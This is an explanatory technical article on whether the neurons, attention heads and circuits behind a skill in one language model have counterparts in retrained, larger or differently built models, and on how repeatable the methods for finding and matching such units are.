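# Consistency of skill-specific units across random seeds, model sizes and model families

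## Neurons, skills and what counts as the same unit in two models

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers can often find a small set of parts inside the model that one skill depends on, such as judging whether a film review is favorable. These parts are called units, and they can be neurons, attention heads or larger modules. The consistency of skill-specific units is the degree to which the units that serve a skill in one model have counterparts in another. The other model may be a copy retrained from a different random start, a larger version, or a model from another developer.

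In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues speculated that different neural networks converge on the same internal parts, an idea known as the universality hypothesis. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) describe its consequences for research in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. If the hypothesis is largely true, a detailed analysis of one model carries over to the next, and the field could build something like a periodic table of mechanisms. If every model differs in its low-level details, spending months analyzing one by hand makes little sense, and researchers would do better to develop automated methods they can rerun on each new model.

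### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part adds its result to the stream. The feed-forward part also goes by the name MLP, for multilayer perceptron. In GPT-2 and similar models it computes

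MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

where x is the normalized residual stream at one token, W_in and W_out are matrices of learned weights, b_in and b_out are learned constants, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The vector in the middle, σ(W_in x + b_in), is the hidden layer, and a neuron is one coordinate of it.

Neuron number j has its own input weights w_j (a row of W_in), a constant b_j, and output weights v_j (a column of W_out). Its activation is the single number a_j = σ(w_j · x + b_j). With h neurons in the layer, the formula becomes a sum:

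MLP(x) = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_h v_h + b_out

The input weights determine which contexts activate the neuron, and the output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream when it is active. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) compares the input weights to pattern detectors. The activation only scales the output vector, so the vector's direction is the same on every input.

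Most newer models use a gated version of this layer. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, write it as D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron has two sets of input weights, a row of G and a row of U, and its activation is the product of the corresponding entries of σ(Gx) and Ux. This product can be strongly negative or strongly positive, so some researchers treat the two signs, or poles, of a neuron separately.

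Attention heads move information between tokens. A head scores earlier tokens for relevance to the current one and adds a weighted mix of their information to the current token's stream. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a head that specializes in adjectives. At the word "creature", it adds information from "scared" and "winged" earlier in the sentence, which makes "fly" a more probable next verb than "debate". The heads in a layer work in parallel, and the layer adds up their contributions.

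### Neurons with more than one meaning

A polysemantic neuron is active on inputs that seem unrelated. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) offered an explanation based on small networks trained on synthetic data. A network may have more features, or properties of the input that it represents, than it has dimensions. If each feature is rarely present, the network can give them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a readout of one feature also picks up any overlapping feature that is present.

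However, polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that features at right angles to one another still produce polysemantic neurons if their directions do not line up with the neurons. Suppose one feature raises both neurons of a two-neuron layer equally, and another raises the first neuron and lowers the second by the same amount. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though the features do not interfere with each other.

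Researchers disagree about how common either situation is in current models. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main role. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, have a single role or one that far outweighs the others, though some are genuinely polysemantic. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to the residual stream and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in that paper promotes the token "John" both in a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and in a prompt about who wrote the Gospel of John, so its inputs look unrelated but its output is the same.

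*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata and Tigges, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the largest model needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. This is compatible with the estimate of one main job per neuron, since a prediction can use many neurons that each have one job.

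The dispute matters for comparisons between models because two networks could learn the same features but divide them among their neurons differently. A researcher who compared individual neurons would then find little agreement between the models.

### Why a neuron's number means nothing

The feed-forward output is a sum, so it does not depend on the order of its terms. For example, suppose a layer has one input number, two neurons and the nonlinearity ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The table gives each neuron's input weight, then its output weight.

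| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output for x = 4 | Output for x = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2 | −1, 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Neurons swapped with all their weights | −1, 3 | 1, 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Only the input weights swapped | −1, 2 | 1, 3 | 12 | 8 |

The swap in the middle row changes every weight in the layer but leaves its function intact. The same holds for any reordering of any number of neurons. This property is called permutation symmetry, and *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states it in general form. A layer of GPT2-medium has 4,096 neurons, and the number of ways to order them has more than 13,000 digits.

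Training does not favor any of these orders. As Zhu and colleagues explain, standard initialization treats all hidden neurons of a layer alike, and the usual optimizers update each neuron by a rule that ignores its number. If a developer shuffled the neurons before training and then repeated the run exactly, the result would be the same model with its neurons shuffled in the same way. A neuron that ends up as number 12 could just as well have been number 3,000. (A training rule with a different learning rate for each neuron number would break the symmetry, but nobody trains language models that way.)

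Zhu and colleagues tested whether two models number their neurons the same way by pairing neurons with similar weights and checking whether the pairs tend to have the same number. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models with the OLMo architecture on the same data, but with different initial weights and data order. At four checkpoints, the latest after 18 billion tokens, the p-values ranged from 0.64 to 0.82, which gives no evidence of shared numbering. In contrast, comparing Llama 2 with Llemma, which was made by training Llama 2 on about 750 billion more tokens, gave a p-value too small to represent as a 64-bit number. A neuron in one OLMo model may still have a close counterpart in the other under a different number.

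Comparing weights directly fails for the same reason. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) shuffled the hidden neurons of fine-tuned versions of four open models, moving each neuron's weights with it, which left each model's computation unchanged. The cosine similarity (at most 1) between each model's weights and those of its base model fell by between 0.93 and 0.99. Two pairs of independently trained models scored 0.089 and 0.158 without any shuffling. A low score can therefore mean either that a model works differently or only that its neurons are in a different order.

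In gated layers, even the sign of a neuron's activation is arbitrary. Flipping the sign of both its U weights and its output weights leaves the layer's output unchanged, so the neuron's counterpart in another model may be strongly negative exactly where the original is strongly positive.

Attention heads within a layer can also be reordered without changing the model's output, because the layer adds up their outputs. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that there is no intrinsic reason for head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job in two models, even if the models share architecture and data. The layer number does carry some meaning, because layers run in sequence and swapping them generally changes what the model computes.

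### What "the same" can mean

"The same neuron" in two independently trained models therefore has to mean a neuron that behaves the same way, by being active on the same inputs or having the same effect on the output. Behavior can be compared more coarsely or more finely, and Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four levels at which networks can agree.

Two networks agree in function if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, such as the same next-token predictions. They agree in algorithm if they also reach those outputs by the same steps; two transformers that both sort strings correctly may use different sorting procedures. They agree in representation if they hold the same information internally, such as each token's absolute position in the text. They agree in implementation, the most demanding level, if individual components do the same specialized work, as when each model has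 a neuron that is active on French text. Agreement at any level is usually a matter of degree.

Two models can share a representation but implement it differently. For example, one might have a neuron devoted to token position while another spreads that information over a hundred neurons. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a statement such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes the mechanism at the wrong level if the participating neurons change from run to run. In their view, a scientific theory should describe mechanisms at a level that stays constant across runs. This is sound advice for explaining models, but it is less useful to an engineer who wants to switch neurons off, because the engineer has to act on the neurons of a particular model.

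Trott's scheme starts from a mechanism already found in one model and lists five ways a mechanism in another model may correspond to it.

| Correspondence | What the two mechanisms share | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job they do, wherever they sit | Both models have heads that attend to the previous token |
| Developmental | The point in training at which they appear | In both models these heads emerge after about 2 billion tokens |
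| Positional | Their absolute or relative depth | In both models these heads sit halfway through the layers |
| Relational | Their interactions with other components | In both models these heads come one layer after heads of another given kind |
| Configurational | A region or shape in the space of weights or activations | In both models the weights of these heads lie in the same region |

The word "functional" has two uses here. Gurnee and colleagues use it for the input and output of a network or a part of it, without describing individual components. For Trott, it concerns the job of a component, and a match in function is the minimum for any claim of sameness. Induction heads exceed this minimum. If the text has contained "Harry Potter" and the current token is "Harry", an induction head raises the probability of "Potter". Trott cites evidence that such heads arise in models of various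 sizes, at similar points in training and at similar relative depths, and by definition they work with another head that attends to the previous token. A neuron that matches only in function is a weaker finding, because a researcher could not use its location in the first model to predict where to find it in the second.

### Four ways to change the model

The agreement to expect between two models depends on how they differ. The smallest change is to keep the architecture and data the same and use a new pretraining seed, the random number that fixes a model's initial weights and often the order of its training data. Gurnee and colleagues chose this comparison for that reason, as a rough upper bound on the agreement to expect after larger changes.

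Models in one family come from the same developer and share an architecture and a training recipe. Models of different sizes within a family differ in the width of their layers, the number of layers, or both. The larger model has more neurons, so a complete one-to-one match is impossible. Models from different families can differ in architecture, training data and how they split text into tokens all at once, which makes it hard to tell which of these caused a difference.

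Developers make a descendant by further training the finished weights of an existing model, so its neurons keep their numbers. Thakur and Khoury devised a score for inherited weights that is 1 for a model compared with itself. Compared with Llama-2-7B, the chat version scored 0.995, CodeLlama, which went through extensive further training, scored 0.336, and seven independently trained models of the same architecture scored 0.0004 or less. A distilled model is not a descendant, because its developer trains it from fresh weights to imitate another model's outputs. A descendant's neuron may change function during further training, but researchers can use its number to find the original neuron and compare the two. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, make this comparison between a fine-tuned model and its base, and report that fine-tuning reuses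 functions that neurons acquired in pretraining.

A list of the neurons that serve a skill in one model is a reasonable first guess at which neurons to switch off to remove that skill from models derived from it, but it is no better than a random list for an independently trained model. In that case, researchers have to find the neurons again or match them by their behavior, and either method works only if the new model also concentrates the skill in a few neurons.

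## Finding the units for a skill in one model, and how repeatable the search is

To compare the units behind a skill in two models, researchers first have to search each model for them. Every search involves some chance because it runs on a sample of inputs, and some methods also start from random settings. Two searches of the same trained model can therefore return different sets of units. If the sets from two different models share only half their units, the mismatch could reflect a real difference between the models or just noise in the search. The amount of noise varies greatly between methods.

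### Skill neurons

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "skill neuron" in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*. They studied RoBERTa-base, a 110-million-parameter model that fills in masked words, on seven classification tasks. One was SST-2, in which the model classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative.

The procedure begins with prompt tuning. The researchers place 127 soft prompts in front of each sentence. A soft prompt is a vector that takes the place of a token but corresponds to no word. Training adjusts these vectors until the model correctly fills a masked position with "Positive" or "Negative", but leaves the model's pretrained weights unchanged. The soft prompts also provide fixed positions at which to read the neurons' activations.

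Let a(N, p, x) be the activation of neuron N at soft prompt p when the input sentence is x. The neuron's baseline is its mean activation over the training sentences:

a_bsl(N, p) = (1/|D_train|) Σ a(N, p, x), summed over all x in D_train

The neuron now works as a very simple classifier. An activation above the baseline counts as a prediction of "positive" (1), and any other activation as "negative" (0). Its accuracy is the share of correct predictions on a separate development set:

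Acc(N, p) = share of pairs (x, y) in D_dev for which [a(N, p, x) > a_bsl(N, p)] = y

Here y is the true label, and the bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A neuron that is reliably low on positive sentences carries just as much information as one that is reliably high, so the predictivity at p counts both:

Pred(N, p) = max(Acc(N, p), 1 − Acc(N, p))

Wang and colleagues ran prompt tuning five times, with different initial soft prompts and data orders, which gave five groups of prompts P_1 to P_5. For each neuron they took the best soft prompt in each group and averaged the results:

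Pred(N) = (1/5) Σ max Pred(N, p), with the maximum over p in P_i and the sum over i = 1, …, 5

The highest-scoring neurons are the skill neurons. The researchers split a task with more than two classes into two-way subtasks and combine the top neurons from each.

On SST-2, the single best neuron classified 91.6% of sentences correctly, compared with 91.8% for the whole model with prompt tuning. The gap was larger on a three-way tweet sentiment task, where the top neurons reached 56.0% and prompt tuning reached 70.0%.

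Choosing the best of thousands of neurons, each at its best of 127 positions, would inflate the score even if no neuron were useful. Wang and colleagues checked for this using untrained prompts. The best neuron scored 52.8% on SST-2 in a randomly initialized model and 78.1% in the pretrained model. Selection alone therefore explains little of the result, and the pretrained model probably had most of the skill before prompt tuning.

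A neuron can be highly predictive without the model using it, so they also added Gaussian noise (mean 0, standard deviation 0.1) to the activations of more and more neurons and tracked the prompt-tuned model's accuracy. Accuracy fell much further when they started with the most predictive neurons than when they went through the neurons in random order.

Wang and colleagues' description of skill neurons as emerging "stably" rests on five trials that all used one pretrained RoBERTa and varied the search seed rather than the pretraining seed. They compared the distribution of predictivity scores across trials. This showed that each trial finds many highly predictive neurons, but it leaves open whether they are the same ones. The closest they came to testing that was to change the words that stand for the labels. Across five different choices of random words, the neuron rankings had an average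 rank correlation of 0.87.

*On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning* (2023) applied the procedure to T5 and found skill neurons there too, though they were slightly less predictive. It also compared ordinary datasets with adversarial versions, whose inputs are altered to mislead a model. The skill neurons for the two versions of a task were similar in T5 but not in RoBERTa, the model where researchers first found skill neurons. In RoBERTa, then, the neurons the procedure found depended on how the inputs were written.

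### A localizer for grammar

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether a search finds the same units twice. The researchers used a localizer, a technique from brain imaging. Neuroscientists use localizers to find brain regions that process faces, for example, by comparing responses to faces and to other objects. The researchers compared a model's responses to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Their main source of sentences was BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. The two sentences in a pair differ as little as possible, as in "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps".

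The units here are coordinates of the residual stream after each layer, and not neurons. GPT2-XL, for example, has 48 layers with 1,600 coordinates each, or 76,800 units in total. The localizer records the absolute value of every unit at the last token of each sentence. It then computes Welch's t-statistic for each unit:

t = (m_g − m_u) / √(s_g²/n_g + s_u²/n_u)

The m's are the unit's mean values on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the s²'s are the variances, and the n's are the numbers of sentences. The statistic is large when the gap between the means is large relative to the spread within each group. The located set is the top 1% of units, which is 768 units in GPT2-XL.

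To measure repeatability, the researchers split each phenomenon's pairs into two halves of 500 and searched with each half separately. The two resulting sets of units overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the phenomenon, when averaged over seven models. Two random sets of this size would overlap by 1%. In a second control, the researchers used only grammatical sentences, randomly labeled half of them "ungrammatical" and repeated the search, which gave an overlap of 1.03%.

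The second control addresses an objection to earlier localizers. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) argued that a search for "language" units may just detect outlier neurons, which have extreme activations whatever the input. If the grammar localizer worked that way, it would have found the same outliers in both halves of the mislabeled data.

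The overlap also depends on the data. With five parts of 200 pairs each, between 21% and 84% of units appeared in all five sets. Some of this drop is expected, since a unit has to be selected in five searches instead of two, each with fewer sentences. In a benchmark with 40 pairs, the unit sets from the two halves overlapped less with each other than with the BLiMP sets. The BLiMP figures may overstate the repeatability, because a program generated the sentences and the two halves are alike in form. Sets from three other benchmarks overlapped with the BLiMP sets significantly more than chance, which suggests that the localizer isn't only picking up features peculiar to BLiMP's sentences.

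The search can find a similar set of units each time without that set being important to the skill. Across the 67 phenomena, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no significant relationship between the split-half overlap and the accuracy lost when they switched the units off (correlation 0.16).

Some localizer studies use a weaker test. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) located units in 20 models with 90% of the test material, then checked whether those units still distinguished the two conditions on the remaining 10%. This is evidence that the units respond to new inputs, but a second search could still find a different set that passes equally well.

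### Hallucination neurons

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a model. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *H-Neurons* that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict hallucinations. They measured how much each neuron contributes to its layer's output as the model answers, and trained a classifier (a probe) to predict from these contributions whether the answer is false. For Gemma-3-4B, the probe was right on 76.9% of answers to general-knowledge questions, compared with 62.0% for a probe that used the same number of random neurons.

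The probe selects neurons with an L1 penalty. Training minimizes the prediction error plus a multiple of Σ|w_j|, where w_j is the weight on neuron j. This drives most weights to exactly zero, and the neurons with positive weights are the hallucination neurons.

An L1 penalty selects neurons less reliably when they are correlated. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on them. The L1 penalty is 1 whether the weights are (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5), so it does not favor either neuron. If the neurons are very similar but not identical, small chance differences in the data determine which one keeps its weight. An L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, is 1 for (1, 0) but 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), so it spreads the weight over both neurons.

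In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) searched the 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B with three sets of questions: TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (questions from web searches). To measure how repeatable the search was, they redrew each training set at random five times and compared the selected neurons by their Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both selections divided by the number in at least one.

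| | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons selected | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Of these, correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Mean Jaccard index over redrawn data | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Share also at the top with an L2 penalty | 10% | 25% | 0% |

Of the 22 neurons the probe selected, 19 had a close substitute that it left out. The probe could still detect hallucinations well, because any member of a correlated cluster is enough for prediction. But if someone switches off the selected neurons, the substitutes may keep performing the same function.

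The Jaccard index gives lower values than the percentages in the grammar study for the same partial overlap. If two sets of equal size share a fraction s of their units, their Jaccard index is s/(2 − s). The grammar localizer's 63% to 95% therefore corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 0.46 to 0.91. Its least repeatable phenomenon is about as repeatable as the TriviaQA and NQ-Open probes, and most phenomena are well above them. The probes' test was also easier in one respect, because redrawn versions of a dataset share many examples, while the two halves of BLiMP share none.

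Changing the questions had a larger effect. The TriviaQA and BioASQ sets shared four neurons (Jaccard index 0.286), the TriviaQA and NQ-Open sets shared one (0.077), and the BioASQ and NQ-Open sets shared none. Two random sets of this size would almost never share even one neuron. The probes also worked outside their own dataset. The TriviaQA probe had an AUROC of 0.868 on BioASQ (guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1).

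*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) found much weaker transfer. Across five models and six domains, the average AUROC fell from 0.783 within a domain to 0.563 in a different one. The domains included law, moral reasoning and vulnerabilities in code, which differ from one another far more than three collections of factual questions do.

Cavus and colleagues also searched MedGemma 4B, a medical descendant of Gemma 3 4B, so the two models' neurons can be compared directly by number. The hallucination neurons found in Gemma with TriviaQA and in MedGemma with BioASQ had three in common, a Jaccard index of 0.231. This comparison changes both the model and the questions, and changing only the questions within Gemma had already reduced the overlap to four neurons. Medical training therefore explains little of the disagreement.

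### Circuits and other located sets

Searches for circuits, which are groups of connected units that carry out one computation, have the same difficulty. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like an opinion poll result. The search replaces the signal on one connection with the signal from an altered input, such as a sentence with a different name, and measures how much the output changes. It averages this effect over many inputs and keeps the connections with the largest averages.

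These effects vary widely from input to input. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its mean, and with fast approximations it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 inputs divides the standard deviation by 10, so when it exceeds the mean, the average still has an error of more than 10%. Connections near the cutoff can then enter or leave the circuit by chance.

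Across three models and three tasks, circuits from randomly redrawn data had a mean Jaccard index of 0.561, compared with 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if it scores above 0.8 on redrawn data.

The settings of the search can matter more than the data. On a year-completion task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one setting returned a circuit of 10 connections and another returned a circuit of 28. The two circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086), but they matched the full model about equally well, with predictions that differed from the full model's on 20% and 19% of inputs.

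Better methods can remove some of this variance. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) developed a scoring rule that tracks how each activation changes as the input moves gradually from the altered version to the original. Across new samples of sentences, the circuits it found were at least as repeatable as those found by the standard method.

However, Wu and colleagues also found variation that comes from the model itself, so no scoring rule can remove it. GPT-2 small uses different connections for subject–verb agreement depending on how the sentence is built. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. This need not conflict with the figure of 0.799 for paraphrases, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject–verb task, and they averaged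 over many inputs, whereas Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each sentence. If the model does use separate circuits, a search with one kind of sentence will miss part of the skill, however often it is repeated. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the examples.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of data had a similar effect on the units identified for safety, meaning a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, they located safety units in four models using ten different sets of harmful requests, where a unit was a row or column of a weight matrix. Units found with all ten sets made up 48% to 62% of those found with at least one. When they excluded units that also mattered for harmless requests, the overlap fell to between 14% and 19%,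 so much of the original agreement came from general-purpose units. This is a problem for removal methods because they need skill-specific units, which were less repeatable.

The repeatability of a search also depends on the size of the unit. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) ran a circuit search with five search seeds on two models of protein sequences. The choice of attention heads and whole feed-forward layers was highly stable across seeds, but the choice of neurons was not. Of the neurons selected in at least one run, 36% were selected in at least four of the five runs in one model, and 18% in the other. This may be partly because the search had to keep a fixed percentage of neurons in each layer, whether or not that many mattered.

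The result also depends on how researchers define importance. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for neurons specific to Chinese and to English in 17 models. With one measure, it reliably located the Chinese neurons but often not the English ones. With another, the pattern reversed.

### A ceiling on agreement between models

These results lead to a rule for comparing models: the overlap between repeated searches of one model is the ceiling for the overlap between models. A short calculation makes this precise. Suppose every unit in model 1 has a known counterpart in model 2. Let p_i be the probability that a search of model 1 returns unit i, and q_i the probability that a search of model 2 returns its counterpart. Two independent searches of model 1 then share Σp_i² units on average, two searches of model 2 share Σq_i², and one search of each model shares Σp_i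 q_i. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

Σp_i q_i ≤ √(Σp_i² × Σq_i²)

For located sets of equal size, the expected overlap between two models cannot exceed the geometric mean of the overlaps between repeated searches within each model. If repeated searches agree on 63% of units in each model, the expected overlap between the models would be only 63% even if their skill units were identical. If the figures are 63% and 95%, the ceiling is about 77%. An overlap of 60% between models would therefore be close to the maximum if both had repeat overlaps of 63%, but would suggest real differences if both had repeat overlaps of 95%.

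For the ceiling to be fair, researchers who search the two models with different datasets should also use different datasets for the repeated searches within each model. If they use the same sentences for both models, the two searches may produce the same errors, and the overlap can exceed the ceiling.

The calculation also assumes that researchers know which units correspond, but matching units is also a noisy search. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) matched neurons between Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B using between 1,000 and 100 million tokens of text. The set of matched neurons became more stable with more text, and the main comparisons used 10 million tokens to balance stability against computation.

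## Matching units between two models

A matching algorithm takes two trained models and a sample of text, and returns pairs of neurons that tend to be active on the same inputs. The approach comes from research on image models. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starts and looked for each unit's most correlated counterpart in another copy. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to 18 small language networks, most of which translated from English. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) matched units across eight vision models that differed in architecture and training objective.

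### From text to a table of correlations

Researchers run the same text through both models and record every neuron's activation at every token. Each neuron then has a long list of numbers, one per token. For neuron i in model A and neuron j in model B, with activations a_i(t) and b_j(t) at token t, the Pearson correlation is

ρ(i, j) = (1/T) Σ (a_i(t) − μ_i)(b_j(t) − μ_j) / (σ_i σ_j), summed over t = 1, …, T

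Here T is the number of tokens, the μ's are the neurons' mean activations and the σ's are their standard deviations. The correlation is 1 if the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Dividing by the standard deviations removes differences in scale, which is useful because halving a neuron's activation and doubling its output weights leaves its contribution to the model unchanged.

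Correlation can miss nonlinear relationships between activations, so Li and colleagues repeated their matching with mutual information, which measures statistical dependence of any form. In the first layer, seven of the eight best pairs stayed the same.

Bau and colleagues ranked neurons by the absolute value of the correlation. One neuron in an English–Arabic model tended to be positive on present-tense verbs and negative on past-tense ones. Its closest counterparts in three English–French models correlated with it at −0.69, −0.58 and −0.48, so a search for positive correlations would have missed them. The same problem arises in gated layers, where the sign of a neuron's activation is arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues used signed correlations, which suits GPT-2 because its neurons' activations can be strongly positive but never strongly negative.

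The algorithm multiplies two activations for every pair of neurons at every token, so it needs on the order of T × N_A × N_B multiplications, where T is the number of tokens and N_A and N_B are the numbers of neurons in the two models. Gurnee and colleagues compared models with 98,304 neurons each on 100 million tokens, which takes about 10^18 multiplications per pair of models. Doubling the number of neurons in both models quadruples the number of multiplications. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, a comparison took about 4 GPU-hours for models with around 100 million parameters and 192 GPU-hours for models with around 30 billion.

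Memory is also a constraint, because the full table for two models with 2 million neurons each would have 4 trillion entries. The program therefore works through the table in blocks and keeps only the best candidates for each neuron. Gurnee and colleagues suggest comparing only nearby layers in larger models, because the most correlated neurons tend to be at similar depths. In a 24-layer model, comparing each layer with the same layer and its immediate neighbors would cut the work to about an eighth, but it would miss any counterparts in more distant layers.

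### Models that split text differently

The formula requires both activations to correspond to the same piece of text. Models from different families often have different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, so token 50 in one model may cover different letters from token 50 in the other. Gurnee and colleagues described this as an obstacle to comparing model families.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* solves the problem by aligning tokens according to their byte positions in the text. Suppose model A splits "neurons fire" into "neur", "ons" and " fire", while model B splits it into "neurons", " fi" and "re". Each letter or space here takes one byte, so model A's tokens end after bytes 4, 7 and 12, and model B's end after bytes 7, 10 and 12. The shared boundaries, after bytes 7 and 12, give two spans, "neurons" and " fire". The algorithm averages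 a neuron's activations over the tokens in each span, then computes correlations across spans instead of tokens.

The averaging loses some detail. If a neuron in model A has activation 0 on "neur" and 1 on "ons", its value for the span is 0.5. Neurons that respond to fragments of words may therefore look less alike across families than they are.

### Two filters

Every neuron has a most correlated neuron in the other model, even if no neuron there has the same function. Researchers therefore need a criterion for deciding which of these pairs count as matches.

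Gurnee and colleagues use excess correlation. For a set M of other models, the excess correlation of neuron i is

excess(i) = (1/|M|) Σ [max_j ρ(i, j) − max_j ρ_R(i, j)], summed over the models in M

The first term is the neuron's best correlation with any neuron of the other model. The second is its best correlation after a random rotation of each of that model's layers, which replaces every neuron with a random weighted mixture of all the neurons in its layer. (In practice, the researchers multiply the activations by a matrix of Gaussian random numbers, which is approximately a rotation.)

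Randomly rotating the other model's layer preserves its information and the number of candidate units, but each unit becomes a mixture of neurons. If one of these random mixtures correlates with neuron i as well as the best real neuron does, the correlation reflects a pattern common to much of the layer. It is not evidence that the other model has a particular neuron with the same function.

For example, suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, and neuron i behaves exactly like one of them. A rotation by 45 degrees gives two mixtures that each have a correlation of 0.71 with neuron i, so the excess is only 0.29. In a layer of 4,096 such neurons, each one makes up a tiny part of every mixture, so the best mixture typically has a correlation of about 0.06 with neuron i, and the excess is about 0.94. Real neurons are correlated with one another, which raises the baseline,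 and a few neurons with very large activations can also raise it by dominating the mixtures.

A neuron is universal if its excess is above 0.5. Between 1% and 5% of neurons exceed this threshold in the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied.

The Rosetta studies use mutual nearest neighbors instead. Neurons i and j match if

j is among the k neurons of B most correlated with i, and i is among the k neurons of A most correlated with j

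*Rosetta Neurons* used k = 5, and *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* used k = 1 by default. With k = 1, two neurons form a pair only if each is the other's best match, so no neuron can belong to two pairs.

The two filters can give different results. The table below gives invented correlations for three neurons from each of two wide layers. In this example, all the other neurons correlate too weakly with these six to matter.

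| | B1 | B2 | B3 | Best in rotated layer | Excess | Excess above 0.5? | Mutual match (k = 1)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.65 | Yes | Yes, with B1 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 | Yes | No |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 | No | Yes, with B3 |

A1 passes both filters. A2 also correlates best with B1, at 0.85, but B1 correlates even better with A1, so A2 has no mutual match. A3 and B3 are each other's best match, but their correlation of 0.35 is too low for the excess filter.

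Raising k to 2 would let A2 match B1, but it would also pair A1 with B2 at a correlation of 0.20. This weak pair would pass because the mutual filter requires each neuron to rank among the other's top k matches but sets no minimum correlation.

### How many matches arise by chance

The mutual filter with k = 1 always returns at least one pair, however unrelated the models are, because the largest number in a correlation table is also the largest in its row and column. If a table with N rows and N columns contained independent random numbers, each entry would have a 1/(2N − 1) chance of being the largest in its row and column, so the filter would return about N/2 pairs. For two models with 98,304 neurons each, that would be about 49,000 meaningless pairs.

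Real correlations are not independent, so researchers have to measure the chance level. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* reports two such null tests. One of them, which matched neurons between untrained networks with random weights, produced few matches and no systematic trend with size. For pairs of untrained Pythia models, the number of matches stayed between 51 and 143 while the number of neurons per model rose from 3,072 to 98,304. This was about 10% of the number after training for the smallest models and 2% for the largest. A larger pool of candidates therefore does not by itself produce many more matches.

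The other test used trained models but shuffled the text positions of one model's activations, so the algorithm compared the two models on different pieces of text. Every neuron kept the same set of activation values, but any shared response to the text disappeared. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, and the number again did not increase steadily with size. This is far below N/2, probably because neurons within a model are correlated and many share the same best candidate.

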